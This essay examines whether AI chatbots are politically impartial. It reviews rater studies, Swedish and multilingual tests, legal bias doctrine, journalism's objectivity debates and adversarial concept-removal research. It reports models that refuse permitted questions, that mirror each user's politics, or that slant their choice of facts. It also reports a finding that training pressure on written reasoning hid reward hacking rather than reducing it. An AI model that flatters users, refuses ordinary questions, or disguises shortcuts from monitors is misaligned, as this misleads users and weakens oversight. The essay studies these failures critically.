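Both parties mostly saw a left-wing slant, though they disagreed about its size. If the hostile media effect were the only cause, Democrats would have complained of a right-wing slant, as the pro-Arab students complained of a pro-Israeli one. So something in the answers, not just the readers' own politics, caused the perceived slant. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, so it is understandable that Democrats, too, would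 call it left-leaning.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) reports a second round of ratings, for models released by late summer 2025. Readers again rated every major model except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They placed Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models that Hall compares by party. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to the answers that readers had rated as unslanted.

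Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to be neutral. This made the answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and people rated them as better. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often and were more likely to give arguments from both sides. A short instruction can therefore change how readers judge a model's politics, so any verdict applies to a model together with its instructions. The same model may get a different verdict inside another company's product.

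Hall has a good argument for using ordinary readers as the observers. A question like whether to have the death penalty has no correct answer to measure slant against, and the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own product. But readers can only report how an answer strikes them. Harrison quotes Hall's own warning that people may not perceive a correct statement as neutral, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. The 30 questions were mostly about values, where readers' impressions are most useful, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the same people would rate a plain answer on the causes of global warming.

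### Thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from this research to six newer models, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab describes as built on conservative principles, did so in 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. These percentages would all fit a set of 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok would have differed by one answer.

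Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, sets out the method. The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words, in language suitable for a ninth-grader and without using the first person. Thirty words is enough for two sides, just about. Take the question whether America should abolish the electoral college:

> Supporters say the electoral college protects smaller states and forces broad coalitions. Critics say it lets a candidate win with fewer votes and makes most states irrelevant to campaigns.

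That is 29 words, which leaves no room for a recommendation, a fact about how often the popular vote and the result have differed, or any indication of which argument is stronger. Under this limit, a model has to choose between answering the question and describing the debate. With 300 words, it could recommend abolition and spend a paragraph on the case against it, so the same lean could be scored as one-sided in the short answer and balanced in the long one.

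The companies raised similar objections. Anthropic said that Claude usually has more room for context, and Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate test under what it calls realistic conditions, in which ChatGPT usually presented both sides.

Length probably doesn't explain everything, though. All six models faced the same limit, and Gemini's answers were still far more balanced than GPT-5.5's. Westwood and his colleagues had used the same instructions with a longer limit, and readers still saw a left slant, although the models were older. The Post also asked every question five times and found the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments fairly stable. Its figures are good evidence about what a model keeps when it has to leave nearly everything out. Most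 people don't use chatbots that way, but the short summaries at the top of search results are similar.

To score the answers, someone had to decide which position belonged to which side. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and this counted towards its balance. The LessWrong post objects that, for some questions, the Post assigned to the right a position that most Republicans would reject. If so, a model can lose marks for leaving out a view that most people on the right don't hold.

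### The middle of Swedish politics

Swedish researchers reached a very different conclusion a few months later, partly about the same models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from popular online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. An AI classifier then rated each text from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, though the team had not yet finished checking the classifier against human coders.

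The quizzes give each party's position on the same scale, from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree), so the researchers could measure how far each model's average position was from each party's. The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were closest to all six models. But the differences were small, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports Bastiaan Bruinsma's view that the models support no party and that their answers often fall near the centre of Swedish politics.

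The Post had also tested two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers to the American questions, but its answers to the Swedish questions were not measurably closer to any one party. On the American questions, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. On the Swedish questions, it was more favourable than the other models to deporting people for minor offences and to banning burqas in public.

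Part of the explanation is that the two countries have different political disputes. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 counted as left-leaning for endorsing single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. In Sweden every party in parliament accepts tax-funded health care, so an observer can't tell from a general defence of it which party the author prefers. Political labels also differ in meaning. Sweden's Liberals are a centre-right party, so a reader in Stockholm asked whether a chatbot was "liberal or conservative" would understand the question differently from a reader in Ohio.

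The method also gives some reason to doubt that the models really are in the middle. No model produced mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded issue. Bruinsma and his colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the proposals may have contributed to this, and their example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why Sweden should adopt the euro*. A model that complies with such requests will support left-wing and right-wing proposals alike. The five models other than Grok did so on gender. On average they supported introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and also repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), a repeal that the two most conservative parties strongly want. These positions come from compliance, but they cancel out in an average and so look like moderation.

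A model can also land near the middle by taking no position. The quizzes have no neutral option, so each party scores 1 or 2 in one direction or the other on every issue. An AI that scored zero throughout would be 1 away from every mild position and 2 away from every strong one, so it would come out closest to whichever party had answered most mildly, whatever that party stood for. OpenAI's model comes nearest to this case. On 77 of the 107 issues, most of its texts were neutral. A moderate, a yes-man and an abstainer can thus have similar overall distances from the parties, but Bruinsma and colleagues report enough detail to tell them apart issue by issue. The issues also do not all divide the parties along one line from left to right. On a third legal gender, for example, the Social Democrats side with the right-wing parties and the Centre Party with the left.

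### The middle moves with the language

Changing the language can shift the middle even when the model and the topic stay the same. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination, the researchers asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A small program learned to separate the passages for and against, then placed the neutral ones on the line between them. Each model thus supplied its own two extremes in each language, so the researchers did not have to decide what counts as left or right.

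They call the average placement of the neutral passages the *neutral point*. The language of the request accounted for 62 percent of the systematic differences in this point, the topic for 26 percent and the choice of model for only 12 percent. Different models also shifted in similar ways, so the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well.

These percentages are shares of the systematic differences, which made up only 12 percent of all the variation, so language accounts for roughly 7.5 percent of the total. The other 88 percent came from differences among the ten passages within one combination, which answered differently worded requests. The researchers also measured how far various changes typically move the neutral point. Switching languages moved it by 0.284 units, replacing a single word such as "about" with a near-synonym such as "regarding" moved it by 0.163, and switching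 models moved it by 0.085. Some of the apparent effect of language may come from the particular translations that the researchers used.

No language was consistently more conservative than another. Two languages that differed widely on one topic could agree or reverse order on the next, so a developer can't correct the problem with one adjustment per language. Each model also defined its own extremes, so the study shows only where "neutral" falls relative to that model's own arguments for and against. That position differs between Thai and English, but the study can't show which is further left.

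Passing the undetectability standard in English is therefore evidence only about English and the wordings the examiner used. Anthropic's trait uses the terms "conservative" and "liberal" as though the same two sides existed everywhere. A developer applying it worldwide would need to identify the political sides in each place, use local readers and report a separate result for each language.

### The courts' observer

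If every real audience brings its own politics, an imaginary person with better qualities may seem a better choice of observer. Courts have used such a person for decades, because a litigant who has just lost can't be relied on to say whether the judge was fair, but justice would suffer if nobody outside the courtroom could trust the courts.

English courts test for bias by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts would see a real possibility of it. The test comes from *Porter v Magill*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. John Magill, an auditor, had investigated Westminster City Council's policy of selling council homes in marginal wards, where its Conservative leaders hoped the new owners would vote for them. He announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, and Shirley Porter, the council's former leader, argued that this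 made him look biased. The court decided that the observer would not see a real possibility of bias, because she would have thought the press conference was self-promotion but would not have inferred that Magill had prejudged the case.

The observer is supposed to resist the reactions that Vallone and his colleagues recorded, and one legal case allows an unusually close comparison with their study. Fatima Helow, a Palestinian seeking asylum in Britain, said that she had helped to prepare a lawsuit over the Sabra and Chatilla massacre. A Scottish judge, Lady Cosgrove, rejected her appeal. Helow then learned that the judge belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had carried strongly pro-Israeli articles. The two groups of students at Stanford would probably have disagreed about whether the judge was biased. In 2008 the House of Lords held that the observer would not infer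 from membership alone that the judge shared the views in the articles. Lord Hope described the observer as someone who reserves judgement until she has understood both sides, and who is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious.

American federal law similarly requires a judge to withdraw from any case in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), a judge had ruled in a dispute whose outcome affected a university where he was a trustee. He had forgotten about the university's interest, so it could not have influenced him, and by Gert's definition he may have been perfectly impartial. The Supreme Court still held that he had broken the rule, because a reasonable person who knew of his position would have doubted his impartiality.

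None of these tests requires a judge's politics to be undetectable. In *Locabail v Bayfield Properties* (2000), the English Court of Appeal said that a judge's previous political associations would not ordinarily support a complaint of bias. The observer may know which party a judge once belonged to. She asks whether there is a real possibility that something improper influenced the decision, which is much closer to Gert's definition than guessing a side is. Under the legal test, a chatbot could say that humans are warming the planet, even if most readers then guessed that it was liberal, because the evidence fully explains the answer.

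### A more perfect observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth idealised the observer much further in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how each possible act would affect everyone, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. In other respects she is a normal person.

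Firth saw that he could not describe the observer as "just" or "fair" without assuming what he was trying to explain, so he defined disinterestedness without moral words. Roughly, a disinterested observer has no desires that one could describe only by using a proper name or a word such as "me" or "here". She could want the best-qualified person to get a job, but not "my brother".

Firth's conditions exclude loyalty to a party but leave room for an ideology. The ideal observer can't want the Democratic Party to win, because that wish contains a name. But the observer can want the state to tax the rich more heavily, or to protect life from conception, because neither wish contains one. Richard Brandt raised a related objection in 1955, that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. Two such observers could disagree on whether abortion should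 be legal, and each might find the other's idea of a neutral answer slanted.

An observer who knows every non-moral fact also knows what happens inside a chatbot's network, so she can see directly whether an answer was influenced by which side it helps. If she detects no bias, there is none. The standard would then be correct, but it would lose its main attraction, which is that people can check it from the answers alone. If she may read only the answers, that check becomes possible again, but she could miss a small bias, just as she could miss that of an umpire who shades four or five pitches a season.

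### Is the idealised observer circular?

Suppose a developer says that an AI is impartial if a fair-minded and informed observer could not detect its politics. Someone then has to pick out the fair-minded observers, and "fair-minded" means much the same as "impartial", so the developer can't apply the definition without already knowing what impartiality is.

The Stanford experiment shows that this is a substantive problem. Many students in both camps would surely have called themselves fair-minded and informed. Being informed didn't bring them to agree, since those who thought they knew most were the furthest apart. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "fair-minded", which it leaves unexplained. The idealised observer therefore fails as a *definition* of impartiality. Firth tries to avoid this problem by describing her in non-moral terms, but observers who fit his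 description can still disagree.

The courts can fairly reply that they never offered the observer as a definition. They already have a rough account of bias, as a leaning towards one party for reasons unconnected with the merits of the case, and they use the observer to decide when the risk of it is too great. They don't have to work out what she would think from first principles, because they can rely on earlier decisions, which held that a forgotten trusteeship was disqualifying but an ill-judged press conference was not. Judges give their reasons in public, and higher courts can correct them. A test can work in this way even though nobody could explain its central term to someone with no idea of fairness.

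Critics of the observer test point out that a real judge decides what the imaginary observer would think, and may credit her with a lawyer's confidence in other lawyers. The legal scholar Abimbola Olowofoyeku argued in 2009 that English courts should drop her and go back to asking openly whether the court itself sees a real danger of bias. What the observer would think also changes over time. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003), the House of Lords stopped barristers who sat as part-time judges in an employment tribunal from appearing as advocates before lay members with whom they had sat. The Lords remarked that the public might no longer accept what it had accepted years before.

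More important for AI, the courts use the observer only to judge appearances and have a separate rule against actual bias. The American statute requires a judge with a personal bias concerning a party to withdraw, whether or not anyone would suspect the bias. The parties may waive an objection to the appearance of partiality, but not to actual bias. In England, proof of actual bias is also enough by itself to disqualify a judge. Litigants rarely try to prove it, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about what influenced her. In *Locabail*, the Court of Appeal gave this difficulty as a reason for letting litigants rely on the easier test of apparent bias.

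A developer who borrowed only the first rule would be testing whether an AI appears biased, not whether it actually is. Actual bias is so hard to prove in court because a litigant can't make a judge hear the same case again with the parties exchanged. It is easier to test for in a chatbot, since a developer can ask the same question a thousand times and change only which side the answer would help.

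## Ways to pass the test without being impartial

An AI that isn't impartial can keep observers from guessing its politics in at least six ways. It can refuse to answer, answer vaguely, take the midpoint between the two sides, agree with whoever is asking, lean left on some issues and right on others, or avoid partisan words while choosing facts that help one side. Neither the AI nor its developer has to intend any of this, since a developer who rewards an AI for hiding its side will reward all six. The question of whether abortion should be legal illustrates each one.

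### Refusing or saying little

An AI that replies "I don't take positions on abortion" gives an observer almost no evidence of its politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. When a chatbot declined to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Most chose after one or two reminders. Google's Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. When Claude did choose, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary.

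The quizzes asked mostly about preferences, so an AI that declines to answer them is no more suspicious than a doctor who declines to tell a patient how she votes. Refusal becomes a problem when the question is factual. For example, some opponents of abortion have claimed that it causes breast cancer, but large studies have found that it doesn't. If a user asks about this and an AI declines to answer because abortion is controversial, it leaves their claim uncorrected, but an observer would think it was only being cautious.

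Whether an AI refuses can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI models. In most of them the user first revealed a political leaning through small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, refused all 900 times on abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, some of them liberal positions and some conservative, but refused everyone else 97 percent of the time. A user who gets a refusal can't know that somebody else got an answer. (Timoneda counts describing both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, so many of these replies were probably still useful.)

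An AI can also answer at length and say very little. "Abortion raises deep questions about life and liberty, and thoughtful people disagree" is true, and either party could have written it. But the AI is partial if it is vague only when a precise answer would hurt one side.

Something like this may already happen in news summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 American news articles with summaries written by AI features in three web browsers. The summaries were usually at least as neutral as the articles. But Microsoft's Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and only 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The other two browsers showed no such gap when summarising the same articles, so the articles alone don't explain it. Someone who reads only the summaries sees bland text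 in both cases and can't tell whose arguments Edge has softened.

### Taking the midpoint

Timoneda scored answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An AI could aim for 5 every time, for instance by saying that abortion should be legal early in pregnancy and restricted later. Most observers would call it a moderate and stop trying to guess its party. In one of the Brookings quizzes, the chatbots had to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly all gave both parties 50 or didn't answer, but Gab's Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

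The midpoint between two political views is also a position. On abortion, both people who think it is killing and people who think it is a right reject the midpoint. An AI that always takes the midpoint may be impartial between liberals and conservatives but favour centrists over both.

Taking the midpoint also gives each side a reason to exaggerate. If conservatives ask for 2 and liberals for 8, the midpoint is 5. If conservatives then demand 0, it drops to 4, although nobody has offered a new argument. Someone also has to decide which compromise counts as the middle. In 2022, the Republican senator Lindsey Graham proposed a national ban on abortion after 15 weeks of pregnancy, and Democrats opposed it, although a 15-week limit sounds like a compromise.

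### Agreeing with each user

An AI that mirrors its users tells a liberal that abortion should be legal and a conservative that it should not be. Each of them thinks the AI is on their side, so their guesses about its politics would cancel out if combined.

Timoneda found mirroring on abortion in every model that took any positions. GPT-5.5, which answered 93 percent of the time, averaged 8.4 with liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. It averaged 6.8 with users who had revealed nothing, so it started on the liberal side and moved by similar amounts towards both groups. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three-quarters of the time, but it had often already given its view before the user asked the question. Its reply to the user's previous remark averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, but an examiner who looked only at the answer to the question would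 have recorded a refusal and missed this difference.

Averages hide this behaviour, because answers of 10 to half the users and 0 to the other half average 5, the same score that researchers often give a refusal. With refusals scored as 5, Timoneda's averages for Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 are close, at 5.10 and 4.72. But the two releases treated users differently. When users pressed Grok 3 into taking a position, it averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberals, who got answers averaging 4.7 at most, but it still gave strong conservatives answers averaging 0.8.

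Users don't have to state an opinion for this to happen. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested shifted their stance when the user gave only an identity label, from which the model inferred the user's politics. Models can also infer a user's politics from earlier chats. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), users tended to rate the models' guesses about their political views as "somewhat" or "very" accurate.

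The usual explanation for mirroring is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree. Models can still avoid mirroring, however. All six models in Timoneda's study agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but on climate change four of them gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers.

Mirroring each user's politics is not impartial by Gert's definition, even if it helps liberals as often as conservatives, because within each conversation the AI chooses its answer according to which side the answer will please. It sides against the user's opponents every time, and users never hear the best case against their own view.

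### Leaning both ways

An AI could argue for legal abortion and against gun control. An observer who counted its liberal and conservative answers would find one of each.

The browser summaries come close to a real example of opposite leans cancelling out. Xia and colleagues found that the summaries toned down 36 percent of right-leaning articles on abortion and 29 percent of left-leaning ones. On guns, they toned down 28 percent of right-leaning articles and 36 percent of left-leaning ones. Averaged across the two topics, the figures are 32 percent for right-leaning articles and 32.5 percent for left-leaning ones, so the leans nearly cancel out. The summaries also moved left on gender and right on religion and the economy. Xia and colleagues suggest that the summaries drift towards whichever party the public associates with the issue, though they moved left on immigration, which is usually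 thought of as a Republican issue.

These leans are small, but large leans in opposite directions would cancel out too. A voter who asks about abortion before a state referendum on it still gets a slanted answer, even if the AI leans the other way on guns. If every issue counts equally, an AI can also pass by favoring one side on the issue that will decide an election and the other side on an issue hardly anyone cares about.

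### Choosing the facts

An AI can favor one side through its choice of true facts. More than 90 percent of American abortions take place in the first 13 weeks of pregnancy, and about one percent, or several thousand a year, take place at 21 weeks or later. Both figures come from the same kind of official statistics, but the first makes strict limits seem unnecessary and the second makes them seem urgent. An AI could give only the figure that helped its side, in words both parties use equally often, and a program that counts partisan phrases would not detect the bias. A journalist who keeps her politics private can do the same. The order of clauses also matters, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* illustrates. "Abortion is safe, although complications occur" leaves a different impression from "Complications occur, although abortion is safe."

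There is some evidence that accurate, neutral-looking text can shift opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories of minorities. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers then scored the readers' views on related issues from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Readers of GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57 when nobody had asked the model to take a side, and 3.67 when it had been asked for a liberal framing.

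The model's default framing had about half the effect of a deliberate one. The effect is small, the experiment covered only two events and an older model, and Wikipedia is an imperfect baseline because its own summaries may be slanted. The experiment still shows that readers can end up with different opinions without anyone telling them anything false or urging them to believe anything.

People are also bad at noticing such influence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* quotes the summary of a study in which people wrote with an AI that made slanted suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them before or after did not reduce the shift. Most of them were unaware of the slant or its effect on them, so they would have made poor observers for the test.

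### Training an AI to beat a detector

When a developer trains an AI so that observers can't detect its politics, the AI gets practice at all these ways of passing the test without being impartial. Machine-learning researchers have long worked on the similar problem of making a system hide an attribute from a detector.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted a program to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, without its predictions depending on their gender. Deleting the gender column isn't enough, because other columns give clues to it. Their method, now called adversarial removal, works like this:

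1. One network, the *encoder*, turns each record into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A second network, the *adversary*, tries to guess the person's gender from the representation, and training improves its guesses.
3. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the adversary guesses worse, while a third network must still be able to predict income from the same numbers.
4. The encoder and the adversary take turns, ideally until the adversary does no better than chance.

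The full method combines the competing aims in one formula,

L = αC + βD + γE.

D measures how well the adversary guesses gender, E is the error in predicting income, and C measures how much of the original record the representation loses. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. Training adjusts the adversary to increase D and the other networks to reduce L.

Edwards and Storkey point out that without C and E, the encoder can use the trivial solution of giving everybody the same representation. Neither the adversary nor anyone else can then learn anything about a person from it. A chatbot that refuses every question about abortion passes the test in the same way, by giving no information.

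Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone once an adversary can guess it no better than chance. One of their encoders learned to represent tweets so that another network could tell positive ones from negative ones, while an adversary tried to guess the author's race. The race labels were guesses based on dialect and location. Half the tweets carried each label, so chance was 50 percent.

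| Who guessed the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| The adversary, during training | 49.0% |
| New classifier, after adversarial training | 56.0% |
| New classifier, on tweets not used in that training | 59.7% |

The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same data. Its score of 56 percent suggests that training had removed a little over half of a classifier's earlier advantage over chance, although the adversary's score had suggested that training removed all of it. In three other experiments, which hid race, gender or age, the adversary fell to about chance, but new classifiers then scored between 57.3 and 63.1 percent.

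A likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained. The encoder had to defeat only the current version of that adversary, and could do so by moving the information into a form the adversary had not yet learned to detect. A new classifier could train on the finished encoder, which no longer changed. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and several adversaries at once, which helped, but nothing removed all of the information.

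Their networks were tiny by today's standards, and methods have improved. Some newer ones provably defeat linear detectors, which can only add up weighted features, but detectors that combine features in more complicated ways can still recover the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says preventing this is largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) confirms with newer methods that a suitable classifier can still partly recover what adversarial training was supposed to remove. The most hopeful result is *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which offers a method with mathematical guarantees under stated conditions. However, it removes attributes such as gender from a language model's internal representations, which is a much better defined task than removing politics from a chatbot's answers.

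With a chatbot, the answer replaces the representation and a judge replaces the adversary. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports that when the judge rewarded only balance, the model drifted towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides without answering. The researchers prevented this by multiplying the score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was, and by training the model on separate requests that rewarded helpfulness alone. The trained model's score for even-handed wording rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in training but GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge used in training. Both judges worked from the same list of slanting techniques, however, so the improvement is little evidence about techniques that aren't on the list.

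Google reported a related problem in October 2026 (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). When a training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning, mentions of "reward hacking" (taking shortcuts to a high score) in that reasoning fell by 61 percent, but signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent.

### What a better observer could catch

Defenders of the undetectability standard can reply that these cases show only that the observers were too weak. A new classifier detected the hidden attribute in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, and Timoneda caught mirroring by posing as different users. On this view, a developer whose AI passes a weak test should use a harder one.

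This reply is partly right. An observer who talks to the AI as many different people will notice mirroring and selective refusal. If she reports each issue separately, opposite leans on abortion and guns can't cancel out. If she compares summaries with their sources, she can see whose articles the AI made less forceful. Reading many answers together also makes small leans easier to see.

The observer has to stay out of training. Once a developer uses her verdicts to correct the AI, the AI is being trained to pass her test, and the developer needs a new observer. She also has to keep records. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could compare the two releases of Grok only because the conversations with Grok 3 had been saved.

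An observer could read everything the AI writes to everyone, ask it whatever she likes and notice every pattern in the text, and she would still fail to detect some partiality.

Suppose two developers each train a chatbot to refuse all questions about abortion. One thinks chatbots shouldn't discuss the subject, while the other expects accurate answers to hurt the side it supports. Both chatbots give everybody the same refusals, so an observer can't tell them apart, yet the second developer's choice was partial. A developer could also choose a midpoint rule or a list of trusted sources for partisan reasons. An observer can work out the rule from the chatbot's answers, but not why the developer chose it.

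An AI can also sometimes slant its selection of facts without the observer being able to tell. She would notice if it always mentioned the 90 percent of abortions that happen early and never the one percent that happen late. But nearly all abortions happen early, which is a good reason to mention those first. She can't call the selection slanted without her own view of what belongs in the answer. When a relevant fact is missing, she can't always tell whether the AI withheld it or didn't know it.

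The hardest case is an AI that tells the truth because the truth helps one side. To help supporters of legal abortion, it says that abortion doesn't cause breast cancer, and an honest AI would say the same. The observer can tell the two apart by finding a question on which the truth hurts that side. If the evidence on every question she can think of favours that side, or if the evidence against it won't exist until next year, she can't tell them apart yet.

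An examiner who can look inside the model doesn't need to find such a question. Tam found that the internal pattern separating Republican from Democratic tweets in Llama 3.1 also affects what the model writes, and that changing the pattern can steer the model. An examiner could in principle strengthen or weaken such a pattern and see whether the answer on abortion changes. That would be evidence about what influences the answer. But a model needs some representation of partisanship just to understand a question about politics, so finding one doesn't prove bias.

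## What journalism learned from keeping its politics out of sight

American newsrooms have long asked reporters to keep their politics out of sight, and journalists have argued for decades about whether this makes their work impartial. They usually argue about "objectivity", a word that covers two rules. One is that reporters should find things out by a fair method, and the other is that they should give readers no reason to suspect them of taking sides.

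The early reasons for objectivity were partly commercial. The Associated Press, founded in 1846, sent out bare facts so that partisan newspapers could add their own slant. In 1911 Charles Ross of the University of Missouri observed that newspapers had a business reason to be fair, since none could afford to alienate many readers. The reporter Wesley Lowery tells this history in Columbia Journalism Review's *A Test of the News* (2023).

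### Lippmann's objective method

Lowery took his title from a 1920 study in which the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz checked the New York Times's coverage of the Russian Revolution. The paper had told its readers at least 91 times that the Bolshevik government was close to collapse, and had reported atrocities that never happened. Lippmann and Merz attributed this to credulity rather than lying. The paper's reporters and editors wanted to win the war and stop bolshevism, so they believed most of what they heard from the State Department, supporters of the old regime and government-run news services abroad.

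These reports were badly slanted, but a reader probably couldn't have told from them whether the reporters were Republicans or Democrats, because people in both parties hoped that the Bolsheviks would fall.

Lippmann thought that journalists could not rid themselves of hopes and fears, and that these affected which reports they believed. Keeping opinions out of the finished article doesn't fix this, because the reporter has already decided what to believe by then. He therefore wanted journalists to admit they were not objective and to compensate with better methods, as scientists do. For example, they should check whether an official's statement is true, not just quote it accurately. Lippmann didn't always follow his own advice, and during the Second World War he used his newspaper column to spread racist misinformation about Japanese Americans.

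Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel later turned the idea into rules in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001). They call the core of the job a "discipline of verification". Reporters should add nothing that wasn't there, never deceive the audience, be as open as possible about their methods and motives, rely on their own reporting and be humble about what they know. A reporter could follow all of these rules even if everybody knew their politics.

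### Hiding the reporter

The second rule, about appearances, doesn't follow from Lippmann's argument. Leonard Downie took this rule further than most. He had the final say over the Washington Post's journalism as its executive editor from 1991 to 2008. In *Newsrooms that move beyond ‘objectivity’ can build trust* (2023), he recalls that he stopped voting or "making up my own mind about issues". He let his staff vote but barred them from all other political activity.

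Ballots are secret, so nobody could have learned Downie's politics from his vote. Giving up voting could reassure readers only if they heard about it. It might also have kept him from growing attached to a party. His refusal to form opinions seems to have had that purpose, which goes well beyond hiding his opinions. But that refusal is hard to keep up, because an editor has to decide every day which stories matter most, and he can't do that without some opinions.

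Most newsrooms ask for less. Downie and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 news leaders, journalists and other experts for *Beyond Objectivity* (Downie and Heyward, 2023), and many of them were struggling to say what political expression to allow. CBS journalists may express sympathy for victims of gun violence, but not support for an organisation that campaigns for gun control. USA Today lets its staff say in public that Black lives matter, which it treats as a fact, but doesn't let them join demonstrations that could make it harder to cover the subject fairly. The Washington Post tells journalists to avoid anything on social media that would make "reasonable people" question their independence. This test is much like the courts' imaginary observer, except that newsrooms have no past judgments to show what she would think.

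Editors who guess at what readers will suspect can be unfair to reporters. Saeed Ahmed, formerly of NPR, told Downie and Heyward that one editor assigned him to cover a pro-Palestinian rally and another took him off the story, saying he couldn't be objective. Ahmed is neither Palestinian nor Arab, and he thinks the editor went by his Muslim-sounding name. In the Helow case, the House of Lords refused to infer a judge's views from her membership of an association, and a name is much weaker evidence than membership.

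The rule can also serve as a pretext. In 1935 the Associated Press fired a reporter, Morris Watson, saying his work was not objective. As Lowery recounts, the National Labor Relations Board and the Supreme Court both found that the AP had really wanted to stop him organising a union.

### What the critics object to

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in 1972 that reporters use objectivity as a "strategic ritual" to protect themselves. Her article later appeared in Spanish as *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* (Tuchman, 1998). Reporters work to deadlines, the people they write about may sue for libel, and their bosses may reprimand them. A reporter who has to defend his choice of facts can appeal only to his own news judgment, which is what his critics doubt. But he can prove that he followed a procedure, such as quoting other people and leaving out his own opinions. He therefore has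 a reason to follow such procedures whether or not they bring his story closer to the truth.

Suppose a mayor says that crime has doubled. A reporter an hour from deadline can't check the police records, but he can quote the mayor and an opponent who denies it. Nobody can accuse him of taking sides, but his readers don't find out whether crime has doubled.

Tuchman explains why reporters would keep up these routines even if they were useless, but she doesn't show that they are useless. Surgeons who count their sponges protect themselves from lawsuits and also leave fewer sponges in patients.

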